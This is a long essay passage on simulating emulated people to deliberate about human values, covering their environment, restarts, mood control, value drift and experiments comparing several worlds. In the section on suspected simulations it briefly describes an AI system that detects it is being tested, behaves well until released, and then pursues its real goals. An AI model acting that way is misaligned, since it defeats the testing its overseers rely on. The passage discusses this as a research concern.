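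Confidentiality would also need exceptions, as it does on Earth when a patient threatens to harm somebody. The deliberators could agree on a short list of exceptions before they started. If a counsellor thought someone was too ill to work, the others would need to know only that she was taking a break. She should be able to ask a second counsellor to review the decision, and her colleagues should not settle any question she had been working on until she came back.

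## What could a simulated world offer that no station can?

Most countermeasures help crews tolerate cramped, uncomfortable quarters. A simulated world could be roomy and comfortable from the start, and hold far more people than a station. Its operators could also pause, slow down or restart those people, or alter their moods. Improving the surroundings seems fairly safe, but restarting or altering people is riskier because the project depends on their judgement.

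### A copied town

Donald Hobson proposed the virtual town mentioned earlier in the discussion under Armstrong's post. His research team would pick a pleasant real town and have an AI system generate a virtual one that matched enough facts about it to be convincing. Only the team would live there. He wanted at least 30 people, ideally a few hundred, including many friends and family.

Hobson thought that one person in a crudely drawn world would probably go crazy from sensory deprivation. He thought a good environment would resemble a research department more than a white room with only a keyboard. Building it by hand would take too long, so the AI would have to fill in thousands of small details without choosing them to influence the residents. He did not consider this an especially demanding requirement. That seems right for details like park benches, but his town also has a virtual internet,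 and small choices about what appears there could sway people who read it for years.

He gave no evidence for either number. The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of a larger group on computers that could run six people at a speed-up of 1,000.

| People in the town | Share of one's company lost by falling out with one person | Possible speed-up | Outside time for a subjective century |
|---|---|---|---|
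| 6 | 20% | 1,000 | 37 days |
| 30 | 3% | 200 | 6 months |
| 300 | 0.3% | 20 | 5 years |

Increasing the group to 30 people provides most of the protection against a single quarrel. A town of 300 would offer a wider choice of friends and a better chance of finding someone else who likes string quartets, but it would run slowly. Hobson assumed that the project would have plenty of computing power, but giving 300 people five subjective years within one week, as his story requires, would take about 13 times the amount in the table.

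A larger population alone would not prevent cliques. The divided winter crew at the South Pole had 21 members, who spent their evenings in separate groups. In a town, the groups could live streets apart, and somebody who left one could join another.

The computers would also have to be close together. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) estimates that people meeting in virtual reality at 1,000 times human speed would notice the signal delay if their computers were more than about 15 kilometres apart. If half the town ran on a computer across the Atlantic, replies from that half would take more than thirty subjective seconds to arrive.

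### Getting away from people

On a station, two people who quarrel at breakfast will meet again at lunch. In a simulated world, everyone could have a house with thick walls and a cottage on a distant coast, at almost no cost, and travel between them instantly.

A virtual environment could also prevent violence by never transmitting the signals that correspond to a punch or a gunshot, as Holden Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. ("Digital people" is his term for detailed simulations of people, including emulations.) This would not stop insults or unwanted visits, so residents would also need a way to keep particular people out of their homes. Shutting out one colleague might end a six-person group's work together, but in a town of 300, hardly anyone else would need to notice.

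Crews in Antarctica see no new faces until spring. A project could scan fifty extra volunteers at the beginning, store them as snapshots and start one every two subjective years. Each newcomer would remember the outside world clearly and would not have absorbed the town's opinions. Arriving could be hard, though, because everyone else might have known one another for forty years. Starting newcomers in small groups of friends would make it easier.

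With several towns, people could also leave their neighbours for good. But if everyone who disagrees with a town's main view moves away, the people who remain will agree more closely even though nobody has changed their mind. The project would need to watch for this, and a fair account of what the deliberators think would have to include the people who left.

### Bodies without illness

When Jerri Nielsen found a lump in her breast at the South Pole, she had to wait months for a plane. A virtual body need not get cancer, and an 80-year-old philosopher with bad knees could go hiking again in one. Karnofsky says digital people could avoid hunger, disease and debilitating pain if they, or somebody looking after them, controlled the environment. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* describes residents who could design their own bodies within a normal range of height, weight and strength.

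Sleep would improve less, although designers could remove the noise, the cold and the snoring neighbour. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of Hanson's book observes that the need for sleep probably lies in the brain itself, so a detailed emulation would still have it. An argument could also still keep a deliberator awake.

Karnofsky suggests that a "good enough" virtual body and environment could be quite simple, because a person could do a lot just by talking, reading and typing. Such a body might be enough for office work but not for living in for years. The lungs, heart, gut and muscles constantly send the brain signals that the person mostly doesn't notice, and nobody knows how an emulated brain would react if they stopped. Many people who lose an arm or a leg still feel it, often as pain, and an emulation without a stomach might have similar trouble. If its brain received no sign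 that air was reaching the lungs, it might feel as if it were suffocating.

Less obvious faults could also matter over time. A person who never felt full might be vaguely hungry for decades, and one whose heart never pounded might be slower to realise she was afraid. These are guesses, but they are a reason for caution. Designers could begin by reproducing all the ordinary signals, including mild hunger and tiredness, then remove the unpleasant ones one at a time in short trials.

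A deliberator's mind might still age even if its simulated body did not. Hanson expects emulations to become less flexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, and to be unable to compete with younger ones within a few subjective centuries. His estimate is speculative, since the longest documented human life lasted 122 years. A deliberator who entered at 50 would pass that age after 72 subjective years, and nobody has observed a human mind beyond it.

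### Pausing and slowing down

A winter-over crew has to live through the whole winter, but operators could pause an emulation for as long as they liked without its noticing. The father who faced a wait of 125 subjective days for news of his mother's three-hour operation could pause and, for him, the news would come immediately. His colleagues would live through those 125 days without him unless they paused too, which would delay the project by three hours.

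A pause cannot rest or calm a person, because no time passes for them. Someone who paused in a rage would resume in a rage. Rest takes subjective time, which running faster can provide. Slate Star Codex describes an emulation that speeds up a thousandfold for a week's holiday and is back at work after ten minutes. Even at ten times the group's speed, a week's holiday would take only 17 hours of the group's time. It would use the same total computing as an ordinary week, because the extra speed would last only a tenth as long. But the holidaymaker would have to go alone or with friends who also sped up.

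A deliberator could retire by slowing down permanently. Karnofsky suggests that digital people who had finished a temporary task could retire to a pleasant virtual life at a low speed, which would take little computing power. Having this option would partly relieve the strain of being unable to leave, which makes the other strains worse in real crews. Suppose a deliberator left a group running at 1,000 times normal speed, twenty years into a subjective century, to live at normal speed. He could see his old colleagues about a month later, when they had finished the remaining eighty years without him.

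Slate Star Codex calculates that an emulated person could retire on very little money by running more slowly. If a calendar year at normal speed costs $100, a year at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents, which $10 in savings would earn at 1% interest. The retiree could live on that interest indefinitely, though each subjective week would take about twenty years.

However, a slow life is exposed to far more history. Both Hanson and Slate Star Codex warn that a war or some other upheaval could end it after very little subjective time. With the same chance of losing the computer every year,

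expected subjective years left ≈ speed-up ÷ yearly chance of losing the computer.

If that chance is 1%, a retiree can expect to experience about a hundred years at normal speed, but only about five weeks at a thousandth of that speed. A project that promises its deliberators a retirement should therefore promise one at normal speed or faster.

Retirement also depends on whoever owns the computer. Cold Takes sketches some legal protections, starting with a prepaid contract for each digital person that would last until at least a hundred years after the original's birth. The owner would need the residents' consent to change the environment significantly, and would have to stop running anyone who asked to stop existing. If the original was 60 at the time of the scan, the contract would guarantee forty years of outside time, which is plenty for a sped-up deliberation but short for a retirement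 at normal speed. Residents would need the same protection against being paused, because a paused person cannot object.

### Always starting fresh

Snapshots would allow a project to use people only when they were at their best. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes operators who regularly save an emulation's state and find the moment when it works best. They start a copy from that moment for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

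Slate Star Codex gives the example of an emulated surgeon copied after a good night's sleep. When one copy gets tired, it finishes the operation in progress, and a fresh copy from that morning does the next one. The same method could let a deliberator start each day's work with the memory of a recent holiday, though only one earlier version of her would have taken it.

The gain from avoiding ordinary tiredness may be small. According to figures that Slate Star Codex quotes from Hanson's book, mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest, so breaks need only about a tenth of the working day. Skipping sleep, leisure and holidays would save more. Hanson estimates that copies who last a single working day cut costs by a factor of two or three. He adds that they give up the chance to learn from their tasks, which is a serious loss if the task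 is to think about values.

*The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013) proposes another use. People find it hard to work out what follows from an assumption they doubt, so operators could firmly assure some copies that the assumption was true and others that it was false, then see what each group concluded. But at least one group would be misled, and a deliberator who knew about this practice could never fully believe an assurance again.

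Restarts would also make countermeasures much easier to test, because copies from one snapshot start out identical, unlike the members of two crews. Karnofsky imagines a copy trying meditation for several sped-up years so that the original can decide whether to take it up. A project could test a yearly holiday or a different working week in the same way. Such a test would still need many copies, and the results might apply only to the person copied. Cold Takes warns that such experiments could lead to enormous abuse if nobody properly protected the copies' right to refuse.

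### A century in monthly runs

Tamsin Leake's QACI proposal (question-answer counterfactual interval) relies on restarts for the whole deliberation. *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* lists posts that present QACI as a way to carry out a long reflection, a long period of thinking about values before humanity acts on them.

The scheme begins with a real person who receives a block of data, the "question", and has a limited time to write an answer. An AI system must then work out what she would have written if the question had been what goal the AI should pursue. She need not settle this in one attempt, because her answer can call for another run from the same starting moment, with her notes in place of the question. In that run she reads the notes, makes a little more progress and writes new notes for the next. As in Christiano's scheme, the AI might only estimate the final answer,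 without running anybody.

The block of data holds a gigabyte, or roughly a billion letters, which would take about 11,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading time would therefore run out long before space did.

Suppose a project divides a subjective century into 1,200 one-month runs, each starting from the same rested snapshot, and reading the notes takes one day per year of past work. The run that begins after ten years spends ten days reading and has twenty left for new work. After 30 years, reading takes the whole month, so the remaining 840 runs have no time for new work. The next table compares this plan with longer runs.

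| Length of each run | Number of runs | Years spent reading | Years of new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1,200 | 85 | 15 |
| One year | 100 | 14 | 86 |
| Ten years | 10 | 1 | 99 |

The monthly plan does somewhat better if only new work adds to the notes, because the notes then grow more slowly as reading takes up more of each month. It would still produce only about 29 years of new work. Longer runs solve most of the problem, but they also give a person more time to despair or drift, which restarting was supposed to prevent.

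Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot after someone has learned what a job requires. One deliberator could read for a month, and fifty copies of her could then each spend a month on a different question. Reading would take about 2% of their combined time. Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned into a single mind. The fifty would then have to write notes for one another and spend more time reading them.

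### What notes cannot carry

Trust is harder to write down than arguments are. A deliberator might spend three weeks quarrelling with a colleague, Daniel, before she realises that he is slow to speak because he is careful. She can write "take Daniel's objections seriously" in her notes, but her restarted self will read this and still find him irritating. She may need another three weeks to find out why the advice was good, by which time the month is nearly over.

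Changes of character are also hard to pass on. Someone who has become more patient or forgiven an old enemy may judge moral questions differently for reasons she cannot fully explain in writing. A restart removes these changes along with any value drift.

It also allows the notes to drift. If the person writes down a persuasive mistake in one run, they will inherit it in later runs, with less time to check it as the notes grow. Leake acknowledged that strange ideas could spread from run to run in this way, but thought it unlikely and offered no remedy. A critic raised the simpler possibility that the person might have an accident during a run and leave no notes. Leake proposed asking a thousand copies slightly different versions of the question at each step and combining what they wrote. This should deal with accidents, but it would not help much against a mistake that appeals to the person's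 temperament.

### Ending a run

If a project actually ran the deliberators, each restart would end a copy who had been living through that month. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember rather than as a death. Shulman compares it to waking up with no memory of a night of carousing.

Shulman also cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer the view that the person dies. But that copy remembers everything up to the end, as Shulman recognises when he distinguishes a person's future self from a separate copy of the same original. A deliberator who restarts from an old snapshot remembers nothing of the month, so the survey offers little reassurance about ending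 the month that way.

Much more can also happen in a month than in an evening. By the final week, someone might have fallen in love, made up with a brother or changed her view of her whole life, and she would know that all this was about to disappear. Hanson thinks copies could agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. She would remember agreeing, but she might no longer accept the terms.

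Slate Star Codex suggests that the emulations who volunteered for such work would be those who don't mind ending. This would bias the membership of a deliberation, because everyone taking part would hold the same disputed view of what matters in survival, and one of their questions might be how the future should treat copies.

It is hard to know how much weight to give ordinary feelings about ending a run. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that may not hold for digital minds. Horror at ending a run may therefore be misplaced, but so may the comforting comparison with a forgotten evening.

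The cautious policy would be to ask each person at the end of the month whether they wished to continue, and to let those who said yes retire. Running 1,200 retired versions of one deliberator at normal speed would take only about 1.2 times the computing power of running one person at a speed-up of 1,000. The social problem would be stranger, since all 1,200 would remember the same childhood home and husband.

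### Changing a mood directly

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists the ability to modify one's own motivations as a possible advantage of digital minds. This kind of control would appeal to an isolated group. A sleeping pill affects the whole body and may leave an astronaut groggy the next day, but an operator might be able to reduce an emulated deliberator's anxiety for one night without changing anything else, or let her start Monday fully rested after a bad weekend.

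Changes that worked so neatly would be hard to find. Shulman thought that altering emulation software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes would usually leave emulations impaired or mentally ill. Researchers would therefore have to harm many emulated people before they found a safe adjustment.

Armstrong's worry about knowing his mind was open to manipulation would apply even to a perfect method. A promise never to use the control would not remove the worry, because knowing the control exists could be disturbing enough. A deliberator might wake up and find that an argument that had troubled her for a year no longer seemed important. She may have seen what was wrong with it, or just slept well. If operators can alter her mood, she also has to wonder whether they did. She can't rule this out by examining her feelings, because the operators could have altered her suspicion too.

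People change their moods with coffee, wine and antidepressants, and most still trust their own opinions. But they usually know what they have taken, and the effects of coffee and wine wear off within hours. A mood control for emulations could be similar if only the deliberator could operate it, its effects were temporary and no stronger than a good night's sleep, and her colleagues could see when she had used it.

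Adjusting tiredness would probably be safer than adjusting mood, since being alert seems less likely than being cheerful to favour one answer about the future. But tiredness also ends many arguments. If nobody ever had to sleep, the most stubborn person might win by keeping the others talking for days. It would be better to try rest, company and a change of scene first, and to reserve direct adjustment for people in severe distress who had asked for it in advance.

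### Problems that more room would not solve

Designers could give everyone a house by the sea, but not the friendship of the same admired colleague. More property does little for someone whose love is not returned. Slate Star Codex imagines an emulation whose girlfriend runs too slowly for conversation and who, with her permission, starts a fast copy of her whenever he is lonely. The copy would be a person too, and she might not want to spend her time with him. A larger town improves the chance that somebody will return a person's affection, but it cannot make any particular resident do so.

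Comfort would make the assignment easier only up to a point. If the deliberators disagree because they give different weight to freedom and happiness, fifty more years might bring agreement, or only produce better arguments on each side. A researcher who makes no progress on a station can blame the noise or the lack of books, but in a town with every comfort she might blame herself. The project could reduce that pressure by accepting from the start that "we could not agree" is a legitimate result.

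If the project was honest with them, the residents would also know that their world was simulated, but they could not easily tell what the simulation was for. Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect that they are being tested and so to behave especially loyally and reliably. An employer might welcome this, but it would harm a deliberation, because residents who believed their sponsors were testing them might give the answers they thought the sponsors wanted.

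One participant in the discussion with Armstrong remarked that the more a person argues for creating copies of herself to do some task, the more she should suspect that she is already one of them. Deliberators would have a more definite reason for suspicion if a project ran identical trials before the real deliberation. With a hundred trials, someone inside who had no other evidence should put the chance that hers was the real one at about one in a hundred. The operators could tell her that it was, but she would have little reason to believe them if they had told people in the trials the same thing. To be believed, they would have to label every trial honestly, even though people might behave differently when they knew they were in a trial.

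## Could a well-designed environment change what the deliberators conclude?

Surroundings influence what people value, so whoever designs the deliberators' world partly determines what they conclude. An undesigned world would influence them too. But a project could find out how much the surroundings matter by starting the same people in several worlds and comparing their conclusions.

A crew countermeasure succeeds if people stay well and finish the mission. A virtual deliberation environment must also keep the deliberators' conclusions trustworthy, and contented people can still be wrong. Keeping the deliberators well usually helps, since exhausted or frightened people tend to reason badly. But the two goals conflict when making the deliberators comfortable hides something they need to know.

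Deliberators in a world without pain would have to judge suffering from memory and books, without what direct experience can teach. In 2008, for example, the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had suggested that waterboarding fell short of torture, volunteered to undergo it and changed his mind almost at once. He must already have known that it was very unpleasant, since that is why interrogators used it, but the experience still taught him something.

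### No neutral place to think

Proposals for emulated deliberators resemble a philosophical view that people should value whatever idealised versions of themselves would value. The ideal version usually knows all the relevant facts and has had plenty of time to reflect. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had treated this view as roughly his best guess but came to doubt that it could give an authoritative answer about what to value. Somebody has to decide what counts as ideal, and each choice favours some values over others.

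Carlsmith asks why the judgements a person makes when calm should count for more than those they make when emotional. A project that gives its deliberators a quiet village favours the calm judgements. Someone who thinks anger is the right response to cruelty might want the deliberators to see more of it.

For questions of fact, people can often find the best conditions for judgement by checking the results. For example, the best judge of the time is the person whose answers match the clock. According to a passage in *Against Utilitarianism*, philosophers who appeal to idealised people typically think values can't be checked this way, because the ideal person's response makes something valuable rather than detecting a value that was already there. Philosophers who believe in independent moral facts have nearly the same problem in practice, because they can't look up those facts to see which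 virtual environment produces the most accurate deliberators.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Before reading it, she may regard the book as a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards she would think it had shown her a better way to live. Whoever stocks the library of a virtual town has to decide whether to include such books, and either choice favors some conclusions over others.

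The order of experiences may also matter. Two copies of the same person might eventually read the same books and meet the same people, yet end up with different values because they did so in a different order. Even if designers gave the deliberators every book ever written, somebody would still have to decide which books they saw first.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that reflection is useless. He thinks hardly any plausible ideal version of himself would want to spend its resources on eating bricks, so these versions may widely agree on some things even if they don't agree at all on others. He suggests treating the ideal versions as advisers, whom real people can follow or ignore.

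If a project treated its deliberators as advisers, a bias from their surroundings would be less dangerous, since people outside could reject the advice. Christiano's 2012 definition of an AI's goal gives no one a chance to reject the deliberators' conclusions. Armstrong objected to such definitions because people can already describe ways the procedure might fail, such as social pressures that change the deliberators for the worse. He argued that a procedure with known ways of failing cannot define human values.

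### An adviser with amnesia

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that it is unworkable to equate a person's good with what they would want if fully informed. A 2013 article co-written by crazy88, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, sets out four of his objections. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, so there would be many fully informed versions of them, who might give conflicting advice.

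Two more objections start from the idea that people can judge some ways of life only by living them. But living one may leave a person unable to give another a fair trial. Someone who has spent thirty years in a monastery, for example, might be unable to judge life in a busy port fairly, even after trying it. The ideal adviser would therefore have to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that suddenly remembering a life would be enough like living it to allow a fair judgement. He also thought the process might drive the adviser insane.

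Snapshots would make half of this thought experiment possible. Operators could take a snapshot of a deliberator, let her spend ten years in a virtual monastery, and then restart her from the snapshot in a virtual port, with no memory of the monastery. The other half is giving one person both sets of memories, which nobody knows how to do.

crazy88 and a co-author suggest avoiding amnesia with a kind of parliament. Several versions of the same person, who have developed along different paths, would vote and bargain with one another. This would give the project a way to combine conflicting advice, although no member would have lived all the lives under discussion. The co-authors also warn that if most paths led to insanity, choosing the members at random might produce a vote by the mad. For a real project, keeping the deliberators well would therefore be part of getting a good answer.

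Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to a perfect existence might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. The parliament doesn't clearly solve this problem, and a comfortable virtual town could make it worse. After eighty years without illness or back pain, the deliberators might decide that ordinary human lives are barely worth living. That would be alarming, because their conclusions might guide a powerful AI. Regular contact with people outside might help, since their letters would presumably show that most of them are glad to be alive.

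### Drift or learning?

The designer of a rival scheme shares Armstrong's worry about value drift. In *25 Min Talk on Metaethical AI with Questions from Stuart*, the designer asks whether the emulations in Christiano's proposal would grow wiser, stagnate in their moral blind spots, go subtly insane because of their strange circumstances, or gradually become different people. The designer would rather identify the standards a person uses to decide what to value, and work out what follows from those alone.

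But the scheme would still need an environment, because brains are probably too messy for anyone to extract the standards directly, as the designer acknowledges in *New Metaethical AI Summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley*. It would have to simulate many possible continuations of a person's life and combine them, and each would take place in circumstances that influence the person. The designer hopes to exclude distortions, meaning changes in values that do not come from applying the person's own standards. A reader replied that one person's bias may be another person's taste.

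Defining value drift raises a similar difficulty, because a person may accept different reasons before and after a change. Asking only the later person whether the change was good is too easy a test, since a deliberator brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing for leading her to pursue them. But relying only on the earlier person's judgment would rule out some good changes. A man who grew up despising foreigners, for example, might refuse in advance a friendship that would end his prejudice.

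Carlsmith considers whether the method of persuasion can help identify distorted views. If a charismatic neighbour could have talked the deliberators into anything, his talking them into a particular view is no evidence for it. However, people who love their home town would have loved another if they had grown up there, and few would call that a distortion. Some harmful ideas might also spread because of their content rather than who promotes them. The method of persuasion is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't define distortion.

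A comfortable environment could let the deliberators' standards of reasoning drift by removing the consequences of being wrong. Christiano, in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, wants people to have the time and safety to work out what they value while trustworthy AI systems handle the competition for money and power. Dai replied that competition may keep people's reasoning sound. He argued that people adopt beliefs partly to show others what sort of person they are, so standards of reasoning might drift as randomly as fashions in clothes. In the past, groups with more effective standards tended to spread at the expense of others, and he asked what would correct the drift if competition ended.

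Christiano agreed that competition is an important check and called removing it scary, but on balance he favoured removing it. He guessed that humanity would lose about 10% of the future's potential value through errors in deliberation that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through errors that are harder to avoid. Dai thought the loss from poor deliberation could easily exceed 50%. Neither estimate concerns emulations, but a virtual town with free food and no rivals would be an extreme case of what worried Dai. Regular work on problems with checkable answers, as in the sample week described earlier, could replace a little of the discipline that competition provides.

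### How much do surroundings shift attitudes?

Brief changes of scene appear to have small and uncertain effects on people's values. The evidence is better for living among different people.

In four experiments that Netta Weinstein and colleagues reported in 2009, people who became absorbed in natural scenes placed more value on relationships and community and less on wealth and fame. In two of the experiments, they were also more generous. In a 2015 experiment by Paul Piff and colleagues, about ninety students in California spent a minute looking up at either a grove of very tall trees or a tall building. When an experimenter then dropped some pens, the students who had looked at the trees picked up more of them. These studies measured answers and small favours within minutes of the experience, so they don't show that a forest would change anyone's moral views for a year.

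Research on disgust is a reason not to rely heavily on the studies of nature and generosity. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that people judged moral wrongs more harshly near a bad smell. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled about fifty experiments on disgust and moral judgement and found an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The reported effects on generosity could also disappear in larger tests.

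Living arrangements have produced clearer effects. In a Norwegian army experiment that Gordon Dahl, Andreas Kotsadam and Dan-Olof Rooth published in 2021, male recruits were randomly assigned to squads with women or to all-male squads. After eight weeks of living and working together, the share of men who thought mixed teams performed at least as well as single-sex ones was 14 percentage points higher in the mixed squads. Six months later, when most of the men no longer lived with women, the difference had disappeared.

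The students at Bennington College, by contrast, often kept their new politics for decades. They had spent years at the college rather than weeks, and many later chose friends and spouses who agreed with them. An influence that faded in the recruits could become permanent in deliberators, who might live with the same people for a century.

It is also unclear whether the recruits had learned something or merely adapted to the people around them. They had seen mixed teams at work, which is relevant evidence. But if that evidence fully explained their views, the views should have lasted longer, unless the recruits forgot what they had seen.

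### Letting the deliberators choose

One researcher in an earlier discussion said he would often trust people who were in a situation more than idealised people who considered it from somewhere safe, and gave Hitchens as an example. Christiano answered that idealised people could choose to have experiences they thought would improve their judgement, and would have far more to choose from than real people do. Dai added that they could wait until they had found a safe way to do it, whereas real people often have to face strange new circumstances before they are ready.

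This is a good reply to the objection that comfortable deliberators would be ignorant. It works less well for gaps in their knowledge that they don't suspect. A deliberator who believes she already understands severe pain has no reason to seek it out, and one who suspects she doesn't may still refuse. A deliberator's surroundings would also influence which experiences seemed worth having. After forty years in a peaceful village, she might consider a month in a virtual slum pointless or in bad taste.

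In response to Carlsmith, Christiano suggested improving people's situation in small steps, with each version of a person approving the next. He thought this could help with obvious problems, such as having to think while fending off a catastrophe, but would soon leave harder questions about which changes were best. He accepted that even the simple steps involve value judgements. People have conflicting desires, and different ways of living may strengthen different ones. Letting the deliberators choose their own changes would therefore reduce the designers' influence over the later years, but the designers would still have chosen the deliberators' first environment.

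Refusing to design an environment would not rule out its influence, because even a copy of the original person's flat comes with neighbours, noise and television channels. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one participant proposed that ordinary people should do the ten thousand years of thinking, passing the task from one generation to the next. That would avoid the strangeness of a simulation, but those people would live with wars, advertising and new technology, and humanity would have to avoid catastrophe for ten thousand years.

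### When deliberators suspect a simulation

Vladimir Slepnev raised a different problem, which Christiano accepted as real. A person in a scheme like Christiano's might conclude that they were probably in a simulation and then act differently. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) describes a similar concern about testing AI systems in virtual environments. A system that recognised that it was being tested might behave well until its operators released it, and then pursue its real goals.

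Deliberators who suspected a test might tell their sponsors what the sponsors wanted to hear. Dai pointed out that they might also favour themselves over the people they were supposed to represent. For example, six friends living in a virtual village could answer that a powerful AI should protect their village for as long as possible.

Telling the deliberators the truth would mean they no longer had to guess whether their world was simulated, but it would not remove their conflict of interest. Guaranteeing their future, as suggested earlier for counsellors, would reduce that conflict. Outsiders could also be especially suspicious of any conclusion that benefited emulations or the project's own members. Such a conclusion might still be right, since the deliberators would know more than anyone else about what emulated people need.

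### The same people in different worlds

Saad observes that real data on how whole populations' values change are noisy and sparse, and suggests studying the process in simulations. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed something similar for deliberators. He would run several copies of himself from slightly different starting conditions, for anything from a week to ten thousand years, and check how closely their answers agreed before seeing them. If the agreement was close, he would worry less.

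The project could extend this idea to test the environment's effect. Suppose it started the same six people from the same snapshots in three worlds, four times in each. Small random differences, such as the weather in the first week and who sat next to whom, would make the four runs in each world differ. After a subjective century, each group would say what percentage of the Earth's land should stay wild. The answers below are invented.

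| World | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest village | 60 | 64 | 56 | 68 | 62 |
| City | 38 | 46 | 42 | 34 | 40 |
| Fishing port | 50 | 42 | 46 | 54 | 48 |

Groups in the same world disagree with one another by a few points, but the worlds differ by much more. To separate the two, researchers can use the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Within each world the variance is 26.7, and the variance of the three averages is 124. Part of that 124 is luck, because an average of only four runs would vary a little even if the worlds had no influence. Removing the luck gives

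variance due to the worlds = variance of the averages − (variance within worlds ÷ runs per world) = 124 − (26.7 ÷ 4) ≈ 117.

The worlds therefore account for 117 ÷ (117 + 26.7), or about 81%, of the variation in the answers. Someone who ran only the forest village would have seen four groups give answers between 56 and 68, and might have mistaken that range for humanity's considered opinion.

If the averages had been 51, 49 and 50 instead, their variance would have been only 1. Luck alone would produce about 6.7, so there would be no sign that the worlds mattered.

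An experiment with twelve runs is still small. By the standard of reliability used in the second section, it would detect an influence of the worlds only if typical answers varied about twice as much between worlds as answers did between repeated runs in one world. With twenty worlds and four runs in each, the variation between worlds would need to be only about 0.6 times the variation within one.

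On computers that can run one group of six at 1,000 times normal speed, twelve runs of a subjective century each would take about fourteen months if done one after another, and the eighty runs in the larger version would take eight years. The larger version would also create 480 people, each of whom would need somewhere to live afterwards. A project short of time might have to settle for runs of a few subjective years, which would not reveal slower influences.

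The proposal to look at the level of agreement first is worth keeping, because operators who saw the answers straight away might decide that the best-designed world was the one whose answer they liked most. Dai later suggested a related precaution for a larger scheme, in which an AI would simulate thousands of different civilisations to see what philosophical conclusions they reached. Simple programs would count and group the conclusions before people decided which arguments were safe to read, in case some were persuasive but wrong.

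### What the comparison could not settle

If the worlds produced different answers, the test would not show which one had distorted people's judgment. The forest villagers might have become too attached to the forest, or the city groups might have forgotten what a forest is like. The project could let each side read the other's arguments after recording its own answer. If the city groups then moved from 40 to 58 while the villagers stayed near 62 after reading the city's reply, the city groups had probably missed something, or the villagers had written more persuasively. If both sides moved towards whatever they had read last, this would show that neither held its view very firmly.

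It could also move copies of each group to the other world for ten years. If people who lived in the village and then the city ended up with different views from people who did the reverse, the order of their experiences would be influencing the answer, as Carlsmith and Sobel feared.

Agreement across all the worlds would be encouraging, but it would not prove the answer correct. The same six people would take part every time, bringing the same upbringing and blind spots to each world. The worlds might also share a fault. If none contained serious illness, every group could underestimate how much illness matters. Carlsmith mentions the more worrying possibility that every version of a person might accept some mistaken idea on the way to full information, whatever precautions they took. Groups might also agree on a number for different reasons, with one protecting wild land for the animals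 in it and another for the view.

Using several groups of people would help with the first of these problems, and using worlds built by rival designers would help with the second. But no number of runs can rule out a mistake that all humans are prone to.

The results might be more useful for ruling options out. Groups that disagreed about whether 40% or 62% of the land should stay wild might all reject paving over the whole planet. A project could rule out what nearly everyone rejected in every world and leave the remaining questions open for longer.

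### Safeguards

Saad lists participants' consent among the ways simulated tests might be ethically better than real ones. As with emulated relatives, the original's agreement before the scan would not be enough. The project would also need to ask the emulation soon after it woke, before the long deliberation began, and again at regular intervals. It would have to explain that the person's values might change, that other copies would live in other worlds, and that researchers would compare their answers. It could withhold which differences between the worlds most interested the researchers, as long as the deliberators had agreed to that.

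Repeated consent may not reveal that a deliberator's values have drifted, because she may still be happy to continue. Before entering, each deliberator could write down which changes in herself would alarm her. One might write that if she stopped caring about her daughter, something had gone wrong. If that happened, her colleagues could remind her of the note, and she would have to explain the change. The note should not bind her, since she might have found good reasons for some changes she had once feared.

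Everyone would also need the right to stop without losing the life the project had promised them afterwards. The results would have to include the views of people who stopped, as well as those of people who moved between towns.

Giving the deliberators control over their surroundings would protect them from a designer's bad choices, but they could also use it to make their world confirm what they already believed. A group that had grown tired of thinking about poverty might vote to remove the subject from the library. Such changes would be safer if they were slow and reversible, and if a second group of copies of the same people stayed in the unaltered world for comparison. Before a major change, the project could also start a copy of a deliberator as she was in the first week and ask what she thought of it. The project should do this rarely, because it would create another person. Her answer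 would not be final either, because someone could always ask for another copy to check the previous one's reasoning.

Finally, the project should publish its design choices before the first run, including who chose the books, what the world left out, and what the operators could alter. When others suggested leaving such problems to wiser simulated people, Armstrong replied that he had found flaws in these schemes that nobody else had expected. He did not trust even idealised versions of other people to notice them in time. He also assumed that others would find flaws he had missed, so he wanted many people to examine any plan in advance. Critics could also submit their own worlds for the comparison. Publishing early would make it harder for designers who disliked the first answers to keep adjusting the village until it produced answers they preferred.
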